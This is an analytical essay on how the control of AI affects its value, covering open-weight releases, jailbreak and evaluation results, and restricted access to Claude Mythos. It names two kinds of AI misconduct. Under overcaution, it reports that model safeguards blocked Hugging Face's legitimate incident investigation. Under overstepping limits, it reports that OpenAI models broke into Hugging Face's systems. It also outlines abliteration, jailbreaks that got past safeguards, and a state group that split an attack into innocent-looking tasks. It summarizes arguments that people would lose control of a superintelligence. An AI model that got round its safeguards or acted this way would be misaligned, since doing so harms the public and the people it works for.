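# Does the Value of AI Depend on Who Controls It?

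## What it means for the value of AI to depend on its controller

The value that a society gets from artificial intelligence (AI) depends both on what AI systems can do and on who decides how to use them. For example, a system that finds security flaws in a program helps the program's maintainers repair those flaws before anyone exploits them. A thief who runs the same system on the same program gets the same list of flaws and can use it to break in.

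Such a capability is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for good or harm, often through the same steps. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives a general reason to expect many more dual-use capabilities. Someone who can control a process well enough to improve its outcomes can very often use the same control to make them worse. Nielsen offers this as a heuristic and admits that nuclear weapons fit it awkwardly, because they depend on a chain reaction that starts at a threshold, which is not much like gradually adjusting a process in a harmful direction.

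The controller of an AI system is whoever can decide what people use it for, who may use it, and who receives the proceeds. These powers may be split, as when a company writes the rules of use, a government decides which customers the company may serve, and shareholders take the profit. A controller is accountable if someone else can question, overrule, punish or replace it. Power is concentrated when a few people can decide outcomes for everyone else without effective checks of this kind.

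Much of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer can make a model open-weight by publishing its parameters, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the hardware can then run and alter the model, and in effect becomes its controller. The developer can instead grant vetted access, which limits the use of a model or a finding to people and organisations the holder has approved, as when Anthropic and a government choose who may use the model Claude Mythos.

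An AI system is aligned if it reliably does what its controller intends. Misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, is easy to confuse with a failure of alignment. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish the two by noting that human misuse can begin with a system that works exactly as intended. Because an aligned system is reliable, it is more useful to a criminal than an erratic one.

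### Harm, access and the division of gains

Arguments about the control of AI often conflate three questions: whether the controller uses the system to do harm, whether the controller lets others use it for good, and who receives the gains. A good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. A scrupulous laboratory that keeps a system for finding software flaws to itself harms nobody with it, but the flaws in everyone else's software go unrepaired. A company that sells the system to every hospital and bank gets those flaws repaired, but may charge so much that nearly all the gain goes to its owners.

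Harm and access fit into one line of arithmetic:

V = rB − mH

Here V is the expected value of an AI system to society. B is the benefit the system could bring if everyone with a good use for it had it, and r is the share of that benefit people actually receive, so rB is the realised benefit. H is the harm from a serious misuse, and m is the chance that one occurs. m includes only the misuse that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If thieves could already find the same flaws with older tools, most of their thefts would have happened anyway. The harm from the added misuse is the release's marginal risk.

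Suppose that B = 100 and H = 1,000, in any unit that measures both. These figures and the others in the table are invented only to show how the terms offset each other.

| Arrangement | r | m | Realised benefit, rB | Expected harm, mH | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 0.95 | 0.06 | 95 | 60 | 35 |
| Vetted access | 0.60 | 0.01 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Near-total secrecy | 0.10 | 0.002 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
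| Open release, less misuse | 0.95 | 0.03 | 95 | 30 | 65 |

When m is 0.06, open release is worth less than vetted access. If that chance is halved to 0.03, open release is worth 65, which is more than vetted access. The two are equal at 0.045. Hardly anyone could tell a 3% chance from a 6% chance for a kind of event that has never happened, so two people who agree about everything else, including how bad the harm would be, can disagree about release because they guess m differently.

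The size of the harm, H, can also change which arrangement is best. If H were below 700, open release would beat vetted access even at the higher chance of misuse. Secrecy beats vetted access only when H exceeds 6,250, and by then both have a negative value, so society would be better off without the system. Secrecy does poorly in this example because it forgoes 90 units of benefit.

The figure of 0.002 also depends on the unstated assumption that the few people inside are trustworthy. If the holder is the likely wrongdoer, shutting everyone else out does little to lower m, and it may raise H because nobody outside has a comparable system to defend themselves with. At m = 0.02, the secret system is worth −10.

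V adds up benefits without regard to who gets them, so we have to consider the division of gains separately. Economists often model a person's utility as the logarithm of income, so doubling someone's income adds the same utility whether they started rich or poor. Suppose 100 people each have an income of 10, and an AI system produces 100 more units. If one person gets all of it, their income rises from 10 to 110 and total utility rises by ln(110/10), about 2.4. If each person gets one unit, total utility rises by 100 × ln(11/10), about 9.5. A sole recipient would need nearly 138,000 units to add as much. Equal sharing would still add more utility than giving one person all 100 units, even if sharing wasted three quarters of the output.

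Those ratios come from the logarithm, so someone who thinks a unit of money is worth the same to everybody will see no difference between the two cases. Whether gains actually spread is a historical question. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) concludes from Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's history of technology that technical progress does not automatically produce shared prosperity. Whether wages rise depends on workers' power to bargain and strike, and on whether the new machines replace labour or complement it.

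### Neutral tools and political ones

Many people believe that technology is neutral and only its users are good or bad. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) collects some popular statements of this view. Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which one person uses to build a house and another to crush a skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry observed that GPS was first used to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas. On this view, the moral difference between one use and another depends entirely on who controls the technology.

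The main explicit defence is Pitt's *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies* (2014). As Miller reconstructs the argument in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, its two premises are that an artefact contains values in a non-trivial sense only if people can identify them there by observation, and that people cannot do this. Pitt uses the example of the plans for a road bridge. The plans give numbers for the height of the span and the depth of the roadbed, but he argues that there is no principled way to identify any of these numbers as someone's values.

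Miller answers with objects whose features are hard to explain without reference to a value, such as the high bars that some cities put between bench seats to keep homeless people from lying down. Miller concludes that an object embodies a value when its function carries that value, the object needs a certain physical feature to perform the function well, and the feature has no other reasonable justification. Heyndels rejects this argument but also rejects neutrality. Pitt describes artefacts in physical terms, such as bricks and heights, but Heyndels argues that an artefact is something made to do a job, so a description that omits the job does not describe it as an artefact. Observers can find out what the job is, much as biologists and social scientists identify functions.

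Heyndels's position seems stronger than Pitt's, but the dispute matters less for AI than its heat suggests. Even if Pitt is right that no artefact contains a value, B and H still differ from one technology to the next before anyone uses them. A malicious owner can do far more harm with a gun than with a park bench, so the technology determines how much depends on the owner. Nielsen accepts something close to neutrality about knowledge, since there is nothing good or bad in understanding how a part of biology works. Nielsen concludes from this that safeguards on one well-run system do not last, because other organisations will build versions without them. If so, the number of controllers matters as well as their character.

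The political theorist Langdon Winner took the opposite side in a 1980 essay, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, arguing that physical things can favour some political arrangements over others. Winner's best-known example concerns Robert Moses, who directed the building of roads and parks in New York for decades. Moses is said to have had some two hundred overpasses on Long Island's parkways built too low for buses, to keep poor and black residents away from the beaches. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, found that the evidence comes down to two conversations in a 1974 biography of Moses, one of them with a planner speaking almost half a century after the event. The authorities barred buses from American parkways anyway, with apparently one exception, and Long Island had a railway and plenty of ordinary roads.

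The story is therefore weak as history, but that is not enough to defend Pitt's view. The strong form of the neutrality thesis is that artefacts cannot carry values, and Heyndels points out that the mere possibility of a bridge like the one Winner described would refute it.

Another part of Winner's essay is more useful for thinking about AI. It discusses technologies that require certain social relations, or are at least compatible with them, whatever their designers wanted. Nuclear power is the standard example. According to Joerges's summary, Winner thought that people could not choose nuclear plants and also keep democratic social forms. That claim is too strong, since many democracies run nuclear plants, but a reactor does need guards and central management, unlike a rooftop solar panel.

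Advanced AI may resemble the reactor. Carvalho expects that, if leading systems continue to require large capital expenditure and proprietary knowledge, a few companies will own them and sell them worldwide. Those companies would then control a large part of the world's cognitive labour. Carvalho notes that this forecast of economic concentration depends on how cheaply rivals can catch up. The cost of building a system therefore helps determine who controls it before anyone has made a political decision about who should.

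Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) extend Winner's question from bridges to social media algorithms. Miller thinks that values in artefacts matter because the artefacts outlast their builders. Unlike the owner of a bridge, the owner of an AI system that customers use over the internet can change its behaviour overnight, so any politics in it last only as long as the owner wishes. Copies of an open-weight model last more like a bridge does, because the developer cannot recall them.

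### Power that nobody can check

Even if a controller did well on every count so far, with no misuse, wide access and a generous division of the gains, the philosopher Philip Pettit would still ask who could stop that controller from behaving otherwise. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) calls a person dominated in a choice when another agent has the power to interfere in it more or less at will, even if the agent never does. Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it, deceiving the person about it, or credibly threatening any of these. An employer who could fire workers for speaking out about politics, but lets them speak at election time, has given them latitude, but they still speak by permission.

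Pettit draws the idea from a tradition that goes back to republican Rome, where the slave of a kind master was still a slave. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Pettit also cites the American colonists of the 1760s. When the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax the colonists hated, it declared in an associated act that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. The colonists objected to this declaration even though they no longer had to pay the tax.

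On Pettit's account, someone under another's power has two reasons for concern. One is the probability that the power-holder will turn hostile, which changes with the evidence. The other is being under that power at all, which stays the same however small the probability is. The model includes the probability in m, but V leaves out the subjection itself. Two controllers could therefore produce the same V even though only the one that nobody can overrule wrongs people.

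Niko Kolodny, whose 2023 book is Pettit's main target, thinks this view counts too many people as dominated. If the mere possibility of interference is enough, then everyone is already dominated by any set of people who might band together against them. Pettit replies that an existing agent's ability to interfere is a fact about the actual world, whereas it is only possible that such a group will form. By that test, a company that can cut off a country's essential AI services today dominates the country's people, but a start-up that might grow into such a company does not.

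Kolodny objects to having the standing of another person's inferior, and Pettit argues that goodwill alone could meet that objection. Torvald, the husband in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, illustrates the difference between their views. Law and custom give him power over his wife, Nora. If he were wholly kind and even regretted his power, Kolodny's objection would no longer apply, but Pettit's would remain until the law changed. The head of an AI company who sincerely promises to use its systems for everyone's good is in the same position. Anyone who finds that promise sufficient is closer to Kolodny, at least as Pettit reads him.

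For Pettit, domination is clearly objectionable only where it affects a person's basic liberties, the choices that people need in order to flourish in their society, such as managing their own affairs, associating with others or obtaining material resources. The power to refuse someone help with holiday plans does not affect these liberties. But Pettit allows the basic liberties to vary with technology and culture, so if people come to need AI to earn a living, the power to withdraw it will affect them.

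The theory comes with two rough tests. People have enough security when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. They have enough control over public decision-making when those who lose out have good reason to put a decision down to tough luck and no need to suspect the authorities of ill will. The second test transfers fairly well to vetted access. If a company turns a researcher away under published criteria, with a right of appeal, the researcher may reasonably call it tough luck. Without criteria or a right of appeal, the researcher can't tell whether the refusal was tough luck or ill will.

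Anyone who can overrule a controller also has power, and Kolodny objects that a people organised to check the state would itself dominate each citizen. Pettit answers that citizens who vote, sue and protest follow a limited set of ready-made plans. In the same way, drivers who all follow the rules of the road avoid collisions together without gaining a joint power to attack cyclists. For AI, the analogy supports giving overseers narrow powers, such as halting a release or removing a director, rather than the power to run the system in the controller's place.

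### Control of a superintelligence

All of this assumes that whoever controls an AI can keep control of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, deny this for superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. According to Hiscott's (2025) *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, their 2025 book argues that people lose control of superhuman AI by default. In their view, it makes no difference who builds it. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, quotes their warning, which covers "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" that uses anything like current techniques.

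*Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, a page on the book's website, argues that good intentions do not help because current methods do not yield AI systems that do what their operators intend: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." Engineers would normally fix such a problem by trial and error, the page says, but the first serious error with a superintelligence would leave no chance to try again. It adds that the Chernobyl reactor exploded even though its operators had a sound theory of how it worked and careful safety manuals, while AI developers have neither.

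Lawfare lists three open questions on which the thesis depends: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The first determines how much the builder's identity matters, as a small extension of the model shows. Let p be the chance that a superintelligence does what its builder intends, and D the loss if it does not. The expected value of building it is then pV − (1 − p)D. Suppose V = 50 and D = 10,000, both invented figures. The expected value is about 100 units higher with a builder whose p is 0.02 than with one whose p is 0.01, a difference of twice V. But building at p = 0.02 still loses about 9,800 units compared with not building, so the choice of builder matters far less than the choice of whether to build.

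So the conclusion holds only if p is low for everyone. If a careful laboratory had a 0.5 chance of success and a reckless one had a 0.2 chance, the choice between them would be worth about 3,000 units. Yudkowsky and Soares put the chance near zero for all present developers because they think none of them understands these systems well enough for caution to help. Someone who rejects that premise has reason to care a lot about which developer is ahead. Their argument also does not apply to the AI systems that people already direct fairly successfully. And it still gives great importance to one kind of controller, the people who can halt construction. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that humanity can stop, and that the main obstacle is that world leaders have not grasped the danger, so on their view these people matter more than those who would own the result.

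If alignment succeeded, the other questions would return. Nielsen sees loss of control as a special case of a wider danger, too much concentrated destructive power, and doubts that obedience alone can keep a powerful system safe. Carvalho asks who controls the people who control the AI, and thinks that oligarchy or tyranny might be little better than the catastrophe alignment researchers fear. A small group that wanted to seize power would need an AI system that obeyed it.

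## Open-weight models: capability that anyone can hold

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up almost all control over it. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on a rented server without an account with the developer, train it further, and share copies. The developer never sees what people ask those copies to do and cannot delete them.

A company that keeps its weights private can limit misuse by checking who its customers are, filtering their requests, banning accounts, fixing safeguards that someone has learned to evade, or withdrawing the model. Publishing the weights permanently removes these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large panel of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, gives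 much the same reasons for treating open weights as a special problem.

Developers can build one safeguard into the weights before publishing them, by training the model to refuse harmful requests. Copies of the model will refuse too, at least at first, but anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals through further training or direct edits. A common method, abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and edits the weights to suppress it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, acknowledged before publishing GLM-5.3 in August 2026 that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model.

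The best open models are too large for most people to run at home. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they fill 320 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer's graphics card holds, so most people who use such a model rent a server or pay a hosting company. The barrier is temporary, though. Models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier's performance within a year, according to a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI, listed in its *Open-weight models*.

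The invented figures used earlier to compare kinds of release also show the disadvantage of a release that can't be reversed. Open release was worth 65 if the chance of a serious misuse was 3% and 35 if it was 6%, while vetted access was worth 50. A developer who thinks 3% and 6% are equally likely expects 50 either way. A developer who starts with vetted access, and opens the model only if the chance turns out to be 3%, expects the average of 65 and 50, which is 57.5. The extra 7.5 comes from being able to decide after learning the risk. However, people lose some benefit during the wait, and the advantage disappears if a rival publishes a comparable model in the meantime.

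### Who publishes, and how far behind they are

Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. The main companies are Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai. *Red Lines*, a June 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with capable open-weight systems. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on December 1, 2026, is the leading American open-weight model.

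*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the day when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on an index of benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo was 177 days behind. In May, Epoch AI used a different index and found that the lag had averaged four months since January.

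These figures probably understate how far open models are behind. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot have trained on, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though faults at the companies that host open models may exaggerate this difference. If the conclusion is right, Raschka's three-month gap is closer to six months. Laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

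Estimates of the lag are a little longer for hacking ability. In July AISI put open models 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, has the newest result: Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on three new simulated networks as a closed model from June. Its weights became public in November, five months after the closed model's release. AISI thinks the gap has stayed roughly the same while the ability available to everyone has risen. If a closed developer restricts a hacking capability, an open model will therefore match it after perhaps half a year.

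Distillation may help explain why the gap is so short. A developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to reproduce them, which costs much less than working out how to produce such answers independently. Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that, if the accusations of distillation are true, open models rely largely on spending by closed laboratories. Keeping weights private also does not fully contain a capability, because other developers can train their models on the answers a company sells.

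Copying a model may be getting harder. According to Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, copiers could once train on a model's complete answers, but the skill of newer coding agents depends more on the simulated tasks and prompts used in training, which labs can hide more easily. That ought to widen the gap, though the December result shows no sign of it yet.

The supply of open models also depends on companies continuing to release them. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimated developers' incentives from data on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. It found that the short-term benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs, so developers must be counting on longer-term returns. A company that stops expecting those returns can keep its next model private, but it cannot recall models it has already released.

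### What users gain

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) gives the best-known estimate of how much open models could save their users. It uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models and carries just under 1% of the market. On OpenRouter, closed models handled about 80% of the text, earned over 95% of the revenue, and cost six times as much as open models on average.

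The two economists looked for cases in which customers used a closed model although an open one was cheaper and better on benchmarks. Switching to the open model would have saved those customers $104 million to $146 million on OpenRouter in 2025. To extend this to the whole market, they used three estimates of its size. Their preferred estimate, $35.1 billion, gives savings of $24.8 billion a year. The largest is $60.4 billion, and the savings across all three range from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion a year.

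In 2025, users saved much less from open models than they could have. If open models disappeared, customers would pay between $350 million and $1.23 billion more, according to *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025). Even the higher figure is less than 5% of the potential direct savings, although nobody was withholding the rest.

The $24.8 billion estimate is a poor measure of the social value of open weights. Much of it is money that customers would keep instead of paying to closed developers, so it reflects how the gains are divided more than how large they are. Some customers also get something for the higher price. Nagle says they stay with closed models out of habit or ignorance of the alternatives, but also for contractual assurances that open models may lack. But the estimate also leaves out the value of everything people build by adapting open models,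 which Nagle and Yue think could exceed the savings.

Customers do seem fairly indifferent to price. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter's traffic, finds that models priced 10% lower get only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Because this compares different models, it does not show how much a model's use would change if its own price fell.

Usage has changed since then. In August 2026, eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter had open weights, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla campaigns for openness, but its survey found that open models reached finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, even though 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones. Users of free weights still have to pay for and maintain a server, and developers complained most about the cost of computing, followed by security and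 compliance.

Some uses depend on local control more than on price. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone. A hospital could run an open model without sending patients' records to a supplier.

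Independence also mattered in an emergency. Axios reported that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the safeguards on American frontier models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help with its investigation. It had to use GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, because other companies controlled the alternatives. In Pettit's terms, a downloaded copy frees the customer from domination by the supplier. Nobody can take the copy back, which protects the customer from losing access but also exposes the public to misuse.

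### What evaluators and attackers have done with them

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes uneven safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used known tricks to get around its refusals. But it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved developing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. Those tasks resembled ordinary security research and didn't specify a victim.

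GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. CAISI graded compliance and detail, but not accuracy, so the result does not show that the answers would help anyone make a weapon. The tests used only prompts, and a user who changed the weights to stop the model from refusing would get more answers.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better at hacking but was still well short of the frontier in July. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route to the target, so the result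 applies to small and weakly protected organisations.

The next model, GLM-5.3, was stronger. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past its safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so their comparison deserves some caution. However, independent researchers also found GLM-5.3 dangerous.

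In that independent test, described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 built an attack on the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and the fix shows where the flaw is. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such fixes to create a web page that read a file from the computer of anyone who visited it. The attack worked on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 of computing each. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed after the researchers had spent around $100,000.

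All of this evidence comes from tests. There is less public evidence of real attacks, and some of it involves closed models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that used an open Qwen model to write commands for infected machines, and linked it with moderate confidence to Russian military hackers. The malware reached the model through a hosting service, so a company could have cut off its access, which would not have been possible if the hackers had run a private copy.

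In a larger case, involving a closed model, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers divided the work into innocent-looking tasks and pretended to be security testers, and Claude carried out most of the operation. Keeping the weights private did not prevent the attack, but it allowed Anthropic to detect it, stop it by banning the accounts, and warn the victims. If the group had run an open model on its own servers, no developer would have been monitoring its use.

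### The marginal-risk test

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a six-step test of a release's marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and the Firefox experiment provides answers for each step.

| Step | Question | Answer for GLM-5.3 and Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would attack whom, and how? | A criminal of modest skill lures Firefox users to a web page that reads their files |
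| 2. Existing risk | How much of this could happen without open models? | Experts could already exploit unshipped fixes, but the work was slow |
| 3. Existing defences | What already stops such attacks? | The browser's internal protections and weekly updates |
| 4. Marginal risk | What does the model add? | Working attacks on six versions out of six, at about $1,000 each |
| 5. Ease of defence | How readily can defenders adapt? | Mozilla patched one of the flaws and could keep fixes private until they ship |
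| 6. Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | That criminals could repeat preparation that cost researchers over $100,000 |

The release clearly added some risk here, though Mozilla can reduce it. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases and judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. The first judgment was reasonable for the models of the time, but the Firefox result shows how soon such a judgment can become outdated.

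The second step is the hardest in practice because the existing tools include closed models that attackers can trick. If an attacker could get the same help from Claude by posing as a tester, an open release adds less than it seems to. How much less depends on how often the trick works and how soon the developer notices, and outsiders can hardly measure either.

The test can also miss risk that builds up across releases, because it compares each new model with the tools already available, including earlier models. If seven companies in turn publish models that are each slightly more dangerous than the last, each company can truthfully report a small marginal risk even though the total increase is large. A regulator could catch this by also comparing each model with the tools that existed at some fixed date.

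### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Once many people hold a capability, the outcome depends on who makes better use of it. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) argues that when attackers and defenders both invest more, attackers often gain at first and defenders gain later. Software flaws are one of its examples.

To simplify the reasoning, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability q, independently of each other. Attackers can use the flaws that they find and defenders miss, which number 100 × q × (1 − q) on average. With weak tools, at q = 0.1, that is 9 flaws. It rises to 25 at q = 0.5, falls back to 9 at q = 0.9, and is about 1 at q = 0.99. As tools improve, attackers therefore have more usable flaws at first, then almost none once the tools find nearly every flaw.

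A head start for defenders leaves attackers far fewer flaws to use. If defenders have a tool that finds 90% of flaws while attackers still find 50%, attackers can use only 5% of them. This is the main argument for letting chosen defenders use a powerful model before anyone publishes its equal, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks to evaluate GLM-5.3 before it released the weights, which is short compared with the months by which open models trail closed ones.

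In the model, a flaw disappears as soon as defenders find it. In the Firefox experiment, however, the published fix helped GLM-5.3 locate the flaw. Suppose both sides find 90% of flaws but a fifth of the repairs reach users too late. Attackers can then use another 100 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 16, which brings the total back to its earlier peak of 25. Better tools for finding flaws therefore help defenders only if they can also install repairs quickly.

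Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both could be right about different defenders. The spread of a hacking tool can benefit a browser company that ships weekly updates but harm a hospital with old equipment. The International AI Safety Report 2026 leaves the overall balance between attackers and defenders uncertain, and Ament and colleagues make no claim about it.

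### Whether concentrated access is the greater danger

Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist and co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he objects that restricting access for safety lets a handful of companies decide who may work at the frontier and which research they may do. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen the model's answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. The problem, for Konwinski, was that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make". Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism.

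Konwinski also thinks secrecy makes AI less safe. He argues that aviation and medicine improved because many people could look for mistakes. The evaluations give this some support. CAISI could examine GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but it used versions of closed American models with some safeguards disabled to measure their full ability. Only the developers could provide those versions. Hugging Face's experience also shows that restrictions meant to stop attackers can block a victim.

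Papadatos replies that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". The Firefox attacks also support this, and biology supports it more strongly, because the human body can't be patched overnight as software can. But the rule works only if every capable developer follows it. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models reportedly does not cover open models, and American rules would not bind the Chinese companies that publish most of them.

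The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. Konwinski proposes a research commons rather than unconditional openness. Scientists from many institutions would share computing power and state-of-the-art models. They could study a dangerous model without publishing it, but someone would have to choose the members, and Konwinski's objection to gatekeepers would apply to whoever did. Open weights are also only a partial remedy for concentration. They let more people use a model, but training its successor can still cost billions of dollars, so the next one comes from the same few companies.

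Most of the documented benefits, such as cheaper text processing, speech models for small languages and private handling of records, do not require a model that writes exploits, so developers could publish models without their most dangerous skills. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights, according to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Yet AISI found the same model comparable to Claude Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. Writing exploits and working through a network are different skills, so weakening one may leave the other largely intact. Anyone with the weights can also try to train the weakened skill back in, and Moonshot would have no way of knowing.

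## Claude Mythos: a company and a government choose who may use a model

Moonshot gave up control of Kimi K3.1 Pro when it published the weights. Anthropic kept control of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It announced the model in April 2026 but did not put it on sale. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Introduces Project Glasswing to Identify and Eliminate Security Vulnerabilities and Exploits* lists eleven of these partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase.

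Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, said that no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and that several developers would soon have equally capable models. Anthropic therefore presented the restriction as temporary.

On June 2 the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on the code of any of the new partners could be catastrophic, and for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people.

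A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with stronger safeguards. The most important of these are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would probably still not reach anything dangerous. The public could therefore use most of the model's abilities, and only the version with fewer safeguards required vetting.

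### The directive of June 12

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using it or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, because American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

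Despite the shutdown, Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos kept access to the older Mythos Preview, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model tested could write the same demonstration, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

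Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is right, though, the order barely reduced the risk, since an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Nationality was also a crude way to sort users. The order covered a hospital technician in Lyon but not an American criminal, though the jailbreak would have worked equally well for both. Officials may have known of something worse, but according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), their letter gave no details of the security concern.

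Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that frontier models should be tested and that the government should block or reverse the release of any that failed, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. Anthropic's complaint about the order was consistent with this proposal. The company accepted that the state should be able to stop a release, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. Pettit's test requires that Anthropic be able to see the order as tough luck. It could hardly do so, since the letter gave few reasons and the company had already quarrelled with the same administration over military uses of its models.

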